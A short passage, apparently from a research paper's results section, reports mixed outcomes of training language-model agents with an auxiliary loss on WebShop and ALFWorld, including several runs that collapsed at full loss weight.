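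Some runs with the auxiliary loss did badly. In the easier version of WebShop, one run roughly matched its baseline and another was 14 percentage points worse. With the 8-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, two of the three runs at full weight collapsed, while the third gave the best result of any run that used the correct predictions. Runs with a lower weight or meaningless text did not collapse.
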